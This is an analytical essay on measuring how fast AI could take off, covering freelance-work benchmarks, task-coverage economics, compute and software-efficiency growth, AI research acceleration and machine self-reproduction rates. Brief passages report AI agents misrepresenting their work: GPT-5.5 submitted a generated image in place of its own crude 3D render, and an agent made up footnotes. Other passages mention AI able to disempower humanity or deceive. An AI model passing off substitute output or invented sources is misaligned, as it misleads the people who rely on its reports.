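AI companies' revenue can understate task coverage because it values tasks at the price of AI, not at the wages people were paid to do them. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, partly because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% should add about $500 billion a year to GDP. But if AI did $500 billion worth of people's work for a tenth of their wages, the industry would take in only $50 billion. Revenue would then understate coverage tenfold, and the error would grow as AI got cheaper.

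### Could do, cheaper, does

Suppose an AI system can translate a contract as well as a human translator, but it costs $300 and the translator charges $100. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, the AI translation would cost less than $100 in about five months and $23 after a year. Clients may still hire the translator because a court requires a certified human translation, or because they want someone to blame for mistakes.

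Davidson's word "readily" covers ability and cost but not actual use, which he expected to lag far behind. He guessed that, if people succeed in building AI that does what they intend, it would take about ten years to go from performing 20% of economic tasks to performing more than 95%, compared with three years for the same rise in the share it could readily perform. New technologies have usually taken decades to show up in economic growth, workers will try to block systems that replace them, and people have good reason to hand over important decisions slowly. He also gave about a 15% chance that AI will still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it becomes capable of disempowering humanity. That is equivalent to about 6% of cognitive tasks, so a regulator who tracked only actual use might see a single-digit percentage until it was too late.

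Companies that care more about speed than cost also use AI where it is expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Heavy use in a laboratory with that budget is little evidence of whether an ordinary employer would save money.

### The Remote Labor Index

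The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

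An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of its 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the following summer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2. This is about 99 projects, with a sampling error of roughly six percentage points either way.

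Part of the rise came from better tools rather than better models. The agents tested in the summer could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. This setup is arguably fairer than the first one because it is closer to how companies would use the models, but it makes the early figures look worse by comparison.

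Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the $600 a freelancer charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, each would have cost about $360. Many attempts used less than the limit, so actual spending was lower, but a real client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

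Checking AI agents' work is hard to automate. Center for AI Safety researchers built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human evaluators' overall pass rate. But it passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, and AI agents still do that kind of task badly.

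Forecasters often summarize AI progress by the length of the tasks it can complete, assuming that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This works fairly well for programming. In the Remote Labor Index, however, success rates did not fall as projects got longer. AI failed at some things that a professional does quickly, such as writing down music by ear, and finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours. An agent that can handle 12-hour projects may therefore still fail at some shorter ones.

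The automation rate probably understates the share of individual tasks that AI can do, because an agent that does nine tenths of a project well and botches the rest scores zero for that project. It could also overstate how much office work AI can do, because freelance projects come with a written brief and end in a set of files, which makes them easier to hand over than most office work. The rate also counts every project equally, whatever its price.

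### Parity with experts on GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy, written with the help of hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it soon after the benchmark's release. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) contrasts that success with AI's muted effect on the economy, and attributes the difference to how people build benchmarks. Testers need tasks they can run often and grade quickly, so they choose clean ones with a definite end, while real work is messier.

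AI's muted effect on the economy is weak evidence on its own of how much work AI can do, because companies may have been slow to adopt it and GDP leaves out most of its use in business. The author's experiments with his own job at Epoch are more persuasive. He gave AI agents three tasks: rebuilding the website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. None of the results was good enough to use. The copying, which takes him about two hours of tedious clicking, went worst in some ways. One agent could not copy and paste the text, and another made up the footnotes. He expected AI to reach a 50% chance of success on the three tasks at dates between late 2027 and early 2029.

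A forecaster who breaks a job into ten tasks and expects it to be automated once AI can do all ten will probably predict automation too early. People rarely list the tasks they don't notice until the rest of the work gets easy. For example, when AI writes good questions for a podcast interview, the hard part becomes asking follow-up questions during the recording.

The models have improved a lot since then, but Epoch still finds a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch is one small research group with demanding editors, so its results may not apply to other workplaces. But they suggest that matching experts on a benchmark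 is a poor indicator of how much of those experts' work AI can take over.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents on the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success rates vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex jobs that involved writing code to run finished models. Longer tasks also need more supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People still chose which research to pursue.

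These figures come from real work in an industry that matters more than most for takeoff speed, since AI that does AI research could speed up its own development. But the success rate includes only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they learn which tasks suit the agents and assign only those, the rate rises without any improvement in the AI. If they grow more confident and hand over harder work, the rate can stall even as the agents do a growing share of the research. To measure coverage, OpenAI would need to draw tasks at random from everything its researchers do, including tasks nobody would think to give an agent.

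### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra avoids task lists altogether. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it stopped working. She names three milestones:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which AI and other machines can produce anything at all without people.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people.
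- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would raise output, because they only get in the way.

In farming, as in every other major sector so far, removing people would always have cut output by 100%, because machines such as combine harvesters need people to run them. Removing the machines would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. So although machines cover a high share of farm tasks, weighted as in 1700, farming hasn't reached even adequacy.

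A hypothetical laboratory shows how the milestones fit together. People working there without AI always produce 60 units of research a year.

| Stage | Output with people and AI | Output of AI alone | Loss without AI | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 3 | 60% | 98% |
| Parity | 400 | 80 | 85% | 80% |
| Cotra's "full automation" | 1,000 | 800 | 94% | 20% |
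| Supremacy | 2,000 | 2,100 | 97% | a 5% gain |

Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She calls the 25% pretty arbitrary, but the choice of definition matters because changing the milestone can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

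She thought AI research was close to adequacy and said she would not be totally shocked if it had already got there. She guessed that it would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within one more year. AI that could also build and maintain its own chips and power plants, and so sustain itself without people, would come later.

The test needs no task weights, because the sector's total output already reflects how much each task matters. When the people leave, output barely falls if the last human task is trivial and falls to zero if it is indispensable. But research output is hard to measure, and the test must also specify how long the AI gets to adapt, since a laboratory might keep going for a week on experiments that people had already planned. The larger problem is that nobody will run the test, because, as Cotra points out, no company would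 hand its research to AI that was only barely adequate. Outsiders will therefore probably not notice when AI passes the milestone. A laboratory could run a small version by giving agents one project for a month with no human help, though it would have to choose a project whose failure it could accept.

### Weak links: 81% of tasks and 2% growth

Coverage can be very high while output grows slowly if the remaining tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In their model, output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of each task:

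Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. At that value, extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. The inner exponent is also negative, so if AI does a task in unlimited amounts, that task's term in the sum shrinks to zero and the other tasks determine output.

Suppose the tasks that AI takes over account for a share s of all costs. The terms for the remaining tasks made up 1 − s of the original sum, and now they are all that is left of it. Output therefore rises by a factor of:

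(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Cost share of tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of what workers earn) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's version of automating all cognitive work. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by only 19% (they give 18%). But the formula holds the work on other tasks fixed, so the people AI replaces produce nothing afterward. If those people and their equipment could do the remaining tasks equally well, there would be 1.5 times as much of that work, and GDP would be 1.19 × 1.5 times its original level, a rise of 78%. A programmer can't immediately work as an electrician, so the gain in the first few years would probably be between 19% and 78%.

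Jones and Tonetti also apply the model to history. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital owners' share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. In 2023, people therefore did 19% of the tasks and earned 58% of the income, the same pattern as in the ten-task example. Growth did not take off, but in the model, productivity would have grown 87% less after 1950 if no more tasks had been automated.

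In the model's projections, people's productivity rises 0.5% a year, and productivity on automated tasks rises 3.6 percentage points a year faster. New ideas speed up automation, which in turn speeds up the search for more ideas. Even so, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend, and growth reaches 2.5% by 2075. For about 75 years, a scenario in which machines eventually do every task and growth explodes looks the same as one in which people always keep 3% of the tasks.

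In a faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth would be below the 30% threshold for explosive growth over most of that period.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and say when each became automated. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they called this method the key weak link in their results. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people could be as low as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The January version also used an elasticity of 0.5 and estimated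 that income in 2060 would be 19% above trend. By late March, after they had changed the elasticity and recalibrated the model, the estimate was 13%. The 81% figure counts every task equally and includes only tasks that people already did decades ago.

Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute how long the links will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to this question of timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

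The gap between the two sides is easiest to see in the pace of automation. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, halving about every 40 years. In Davidson's median forecast, AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years. The historical data cannot rule that out, because earlier technologies such as tractors, welding robots and spreadsheets could not learn new jobs. The data are better evidence for what happens before AI can do every task. As long as people remain essential to some large part of production, output will probably grow much more slowly than task coverage, and the Baumol effect will keep moving spending toward the work that only people can do.

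*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) warns that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. Software is only about 2% of GDP, and in Jones's model, unlimited amounts of it would barely make anyone richer. But if an AI could write software better than any person, someone could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

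## Compute: the input that grows first

Compute, or computing power, usually grows before task coverage does, because a company has to obtain chips and train a model on them before the model can take over anyone's work. Compute can be a rate (the calculations chips can do per second) or a total (the calculations used to train a model). One calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation.

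### Four quantities that people call compute

One possible measure of takeoff speed is the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest run it knew of at the time was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This record can stall while AI keeps improving. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Final training runs also use only a small part of research compute. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

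The world stock of AI chips is a broader measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million. The stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

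Estimates of how fast the stock is growing mostly come from sales of new chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Its January 2026 estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it covered growth from 2022 onward and so included the 2023 surge.

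When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows more gradually. Suppose sales had long grown sixfold a year, so that five sixths of the stock was less than a year old. If sales growth then dropped to 2.5-fold, the stock would still grow 3.1-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third.

Forecasters can also track the compute available for running models, which limits how much work AI can do at once. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Running models depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, so the capacity to run them can grow at a different rate from the chip stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

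The fourth candidate, effective compute, also takes account of better software.

### One year of growth

Software efficiency measures how much less training compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability than it needed in some base year. If a model that once took 10 units of compute now takes 1, software efficiency has risen tenfold. The identity is:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

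Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy splits physical compute further, into the money spent on a training run and the number of calculations each dollar buys. Current estimates give a rough idea of one year's growth in each factor:

- Calculations per dollar double about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so they grow by a factor of 2^(1/2.5), or 1.32.
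- Spending on the largest run must then grow by a factor of 5 / 1.32, or 3.8, for training compute to grow fivefold. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in total compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.
- Software efficiency grows by a factor of about 10, with a great deal of uncertainty.

Multiplying them gives 3.8 × 1.32 × 10, so effective compute grows about 50-fold in the year. That is 0.58 + 0.12 + 1.00 = 1.70 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

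Physical compute can't keep growing fivefold a year unless chip production grows faster. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. A run that uses 1% of them now would need all of them in under seven years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the top labs still have room to expand, but may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how fast the industry can make chips.

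### How fast software improves

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's personal guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and he acknowledges that his guess might easily change.

Many researchers estimate software efficiency by choosing a level of capability, finding the models that reach it, and measuring how quickly the compute they needed has fallen. Usually only a few models qualify, and companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year.

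More careful estimates still disagree widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply gains of about three- to fourfold a year. But one comes from *The Price of Progress*, which infers efficiency from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That differs from the compute needed to train them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses another index of capability and gets about 60-fold a year.

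Some of the gain also comes from copying. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting counts this as a 33-fold improvement in efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A company can't use this method to build a model better than any that exists.

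A deeper problem is that the identity assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued, using five times as much compute would roughly double the Transformer's advantage, even if nobody invented anything. Growth in physical compute would then be counted as better software. However, applying the trend to modern training runs means extrapolating from these small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

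Effective compute also depends on which abilities the benchmark tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 170 on its mathematics index, a record, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Converting these scores into effective compute would put OpenAI ahead on the mathematics index and Anthropic ahead on the software engineering index.

### Davidson's gap of 10,000

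To forecast how long AI will take to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, Davidson divides a distance by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute / speed of crossing it

The gap is the difference in training requirements, which he puts at 10,000-fold, or 4 orders of magnitude. He bases that guess on weak evidence from biology and machine learning, and considers anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

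Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy reaches its three-year median for takeoff in steps, starting with a simple model in which developers get no help from AI. Effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once companies can no longer increase the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run. At an average of 0.5, the 4 orders of magnitude needed for takeoff take 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

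More realistic limits on investment lengthen this to 12 years. Davidson then lets AI automate part of chip and software research and part of the wider economy, which shortens it to 5 years. Varying the assumptions across many simulations gives a median of 4 years, and accounting for AI research being easier to automate than other work lowers it to 3.

The simulations give a shorter takeoff partly because they exclude impossible combinations of assumptions. If AI that can do every task needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and today's AI can't yet do even 20% of tasks, then the compute gap between AI that can do 20% and AI that can do everything must be less than 100 times. So the gap is narrower if AGI is easier to build. Companies can also cross it faster in that case, because the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips and they can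 quickly give it more.

The next table divides Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude by current growth rates, assuming those rates stay constant. The middle column uses the recent growth of the largest training runs, and the last column uses the slower growth of chip sales.

| Software efficiency, growth per year | Years to cross if physical compute grows 5× a year | Years to cross if physical compute grows 2.5× a year |
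|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 3× | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 10× (Ho's guess) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The width of the gap matters even more. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a gap of 1 order of magnitude takes about seven months to cross, and a gap of 8 orders of magnitude takes 4.7 years.

The table also combines figures that may not be comparable. Davidson assumed in 2023 that software efficiency doubled about once a year, an estimate he had lowered because benchmarks can exaggerate progress on real work. Ho's tenfold figure relies more heavily on benchmarks. If part of that gain has little to do with real jobs, a forecaster who uses Ho's figure should also assume a wider gap, since AI will need more of this kind of progress to do all the tasks.

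The framework leaves out some ways AI could advance. It assumes that the methods of 2020 would have been enough to train AGI given enough compute, and it doesn't separately model training data or the simulated environments in which companies now train agents. It also can't be used to predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, which might matter more to a safety researcher than the 20% milestone.

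### Counting chips

Physical compute is the easiest of these quantities to count because so few companies make the hardware. Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, and that three companies make most of the specialized memory inside them. Researchers can estimate sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales, the top is about twice the bottom. That would be a very large error in GDP, but compute growing 2.5-fold a year doubles in about nine months.

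Chips also give early warning, because buyers must order and install them before anyone can train or run a model on them. Large data centers are hard to hide, which is partly why some governments use compute to set the size above which training runs carry legal duties.

It is harder to find out who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Smuggling hardly affects estimates of the world total, because Nvidia's sales figures include the smuggled chips. But it could make country-by-country measures of takeoff badly wrong about China.

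Estimates for individual companies have a similar problem. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI has disclosed more, and its compute seems to have grown about 17-fold in two years.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are used for. The same chip can be used to suggest recipes in the morning and to look for flaws in a bank's software in the afternoon. Effective compute has the same limitation because it describes how capable a model is, not what people do with it.

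### A takeoff driven by software

A measure of physical compute could miss a takeoff altogether if AI began to improve its own software quickly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can fully automate AI research, software will at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–24, with a median of 8. If software efficiency had been tripling every year, a year at the median speed would multiply it by 3⁸, or about 6,600. That is nearly as large as Davidson's whole gap, while the world's chip stock might only double or triple in the same year.

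Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI software multiplies its efficiency by 2^r. If R is total research effort so far, software efficiency S is proportional to R^r. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software allows proportionally more research, so R grows by an amount proportional to S each year. Its growth rate is therefore:

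growth rate of R ∝ S / R ∝ R^(r − 1)

The growth rate rises as research accumulates if r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. At the study's median of 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.8, each takes about 19% more. The study's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and it estimates about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially.

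Ho thinks earlier estimates of r contain two large errors with opposite effects. Many assume that software efficiency has grown threefold a year, and using tenfold instead would make r several times larger. But if much of the measured gain came from training the same kinds of model with more compute, research effort explains less of it and r should be lower. He considers a software explosion less likely than he did before he studied the question, though he still gives roughly a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Trammell suggests that progress might also be slowed if millions of AI researchers struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

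### How much faster AI research runs

Some forecasters try to measure this feedback directly. They ask how many times faster AI progress is than it would be if the same researchers worked without AI. A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference. With a constant speed-up of 2, developers would make in two years the progress that would take four years without AI.

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR combined many test results into a single score. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

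This ratio includes every cause of faster progress. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The extra progress was 0.9 of the old rate, so the speed-up from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that this puts the world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

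The 1.7 is less certain than the 1.9. METR calls the 80% share a guess, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. METR also judged that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. Even the 1.9 depends on the assumption that a point on the score represents the same amount of progress at, for example, 160 as at 130. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the tests also have clear goals and answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on tasks like that.

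Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. AI was already writing some code by then, so the true speed-up over unaided research could be somewhat larger.

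The AI Futures Project also uses a narrower measure, coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, and extends that trend to the uplift expected of an Automated Coder. Successive doublings would take an uplift of 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5. Coding uplift is easier to study than the speed-up of research as a whole, but it usually overstates that speed-up. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, doubling their coding speed makes the whole project only 1.33 times as fast.

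This acceleration would not be obvious from chip sales. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI found weak signs that growth was slowing further. METR found that progress at Anthropic almost doubled in speed during the same period.

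## Physical capital: how fast machines can make more machines

AI chips are a small part of the world's physical capital, the machines, buildings and other equipment that people use to produce things. Most capital needs people to run it, so the number of available workers limits how many factories are worth building. AI that could do the workers' jobs, using robots for the manual ones, would remove that limit, and machines could then build more machines without more people. Forecasters call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion" and usually state its speed as the time the stock of machines takes to double.

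### One kind of machine

The simplest case is Trammell's economy of robots that can make anything, including more robots (the one behind his octopus comparison), with wear and tear added. Each unit of capital produces a units of output a year. People reinvest a share s of that output in new capital, and a fraction δ of the old capital wears out. Capital then grows at a rate of:

growth = s × a − δ

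If capital produces output equal to its own value in a year, a is 1. If people reinvest half of the output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, the continuous growth rate is 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45, or 45% a year. The stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.45, or about 1.5 years. Over a full year it grows 57%, because machines built early in the year help make more machines before the year ends.

If people reinvested everything, growth would be 95% a year and the stock would double in about nine months. That maximum growth rate is the self-reproduction rate. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many goods.

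The same formula also describes an ordinary economy. If capital makes 40% of its own value a year and people reinvest a fifth of output, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. Reinvesting more would not speed this up much, because there would be no one to run the extra machines and *a* would fall. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) as the reason people now consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital.

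US manufacturing gives a rough idea of how fast machines could make more machines. According to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of their physical capital. If all of that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years, or 1.4 years with compounding, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a year or less, because robots could work at night and AI could run the factories better. But factories also depend on mines, power stations and builders, and the manufacturing figure leaves out their capital.

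### Many industries at once

Suppose a plant that builds one machine a year uses half a machine's worth of tools, plus electricity from power equipment worth another half. The economy then needs one machine's worth of capital for each machine it builds per year, so a is 1. If the power equipment had to be four times as large, the economy would need 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 machines' worth, and a would fall to 0.4, even though the machine plant had not changed.

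Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this sum for 398 US industries. He uses input-output tables, in which government statisticians list what each industry buys from every other, along with data on the equipment each industry owns. If x is the list of all industries' outputs and people reinvest everything, then:

x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x

A × x is the materials and services that industries use up, D × x is the capital that replaces what has worn out, and B × x is the total capital they need. To grow at a rate g, the industries must add g × B × x of new capital each year. Only one mix of industries can keep growing at the fastest possible rate, and solving the equation gives the mix and the rate.

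Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that no other technology improves. He replaces physical labor with robots that cost $30,000 each. A robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He replaces mental labor with servers that cost $425,000 each, including the building and power supply. Each server would replace over a hundred workers if a published central estimate of the human brain's computing power is right.

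His central self-reproduction rate is 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. This assumes that plants run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance. At US plants' actual operating hours, the rate is 0.56. The cost of robots and servers makes little difference, since free labor would raise the rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. If the robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.46. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so the servers could lower the rate further.

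In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while robot factories would account for only 1.4%. Binder finds similar self-reproduction rates for other rich countries.

### Poorer ore, building delays and consumption

The central rate leaves out several things that would slow growth. The next table adds them one at a time, so each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

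| Assumption added | Rate, plants running day and night | Doubling time | Rate, plants at today's hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Doubled capital needs in mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
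| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.23 | 3.0 years |

Growing demand would push mining companies toward poorer deposits. Copper is the worst case among the common metals. The ore mined in 1900 was about 2% copper, and today's is about 0.5%. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per ton in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. But aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, and a fast-growing economy would depend much more on iron, which is plentiful.

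Oil is a harder problem, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the oil that remains. If the economy switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs forecast for 2030, the central rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 before allowing for delays or consumption. Four hours of storage also wouldn't last through a night. The table's rate of 0.70 is therefore too high for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

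Delays matter because capital produces nothing while it is still under construction. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a single kind of capital that starts work τ years after someone makes it. The capital that comes into use today was made by a smaller economy, so:

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

Here a is output per unit of capital after replacing what wears out. If a is 0.79 and the delay is half a year, growth is 0.59 per year. Doubling a to 1.58 raises growth only to 0.97, because each month of delay reduces growth more when a is higher.

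Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay between their arrival and the factory's completion is about half the construction time. Binder's table uses average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

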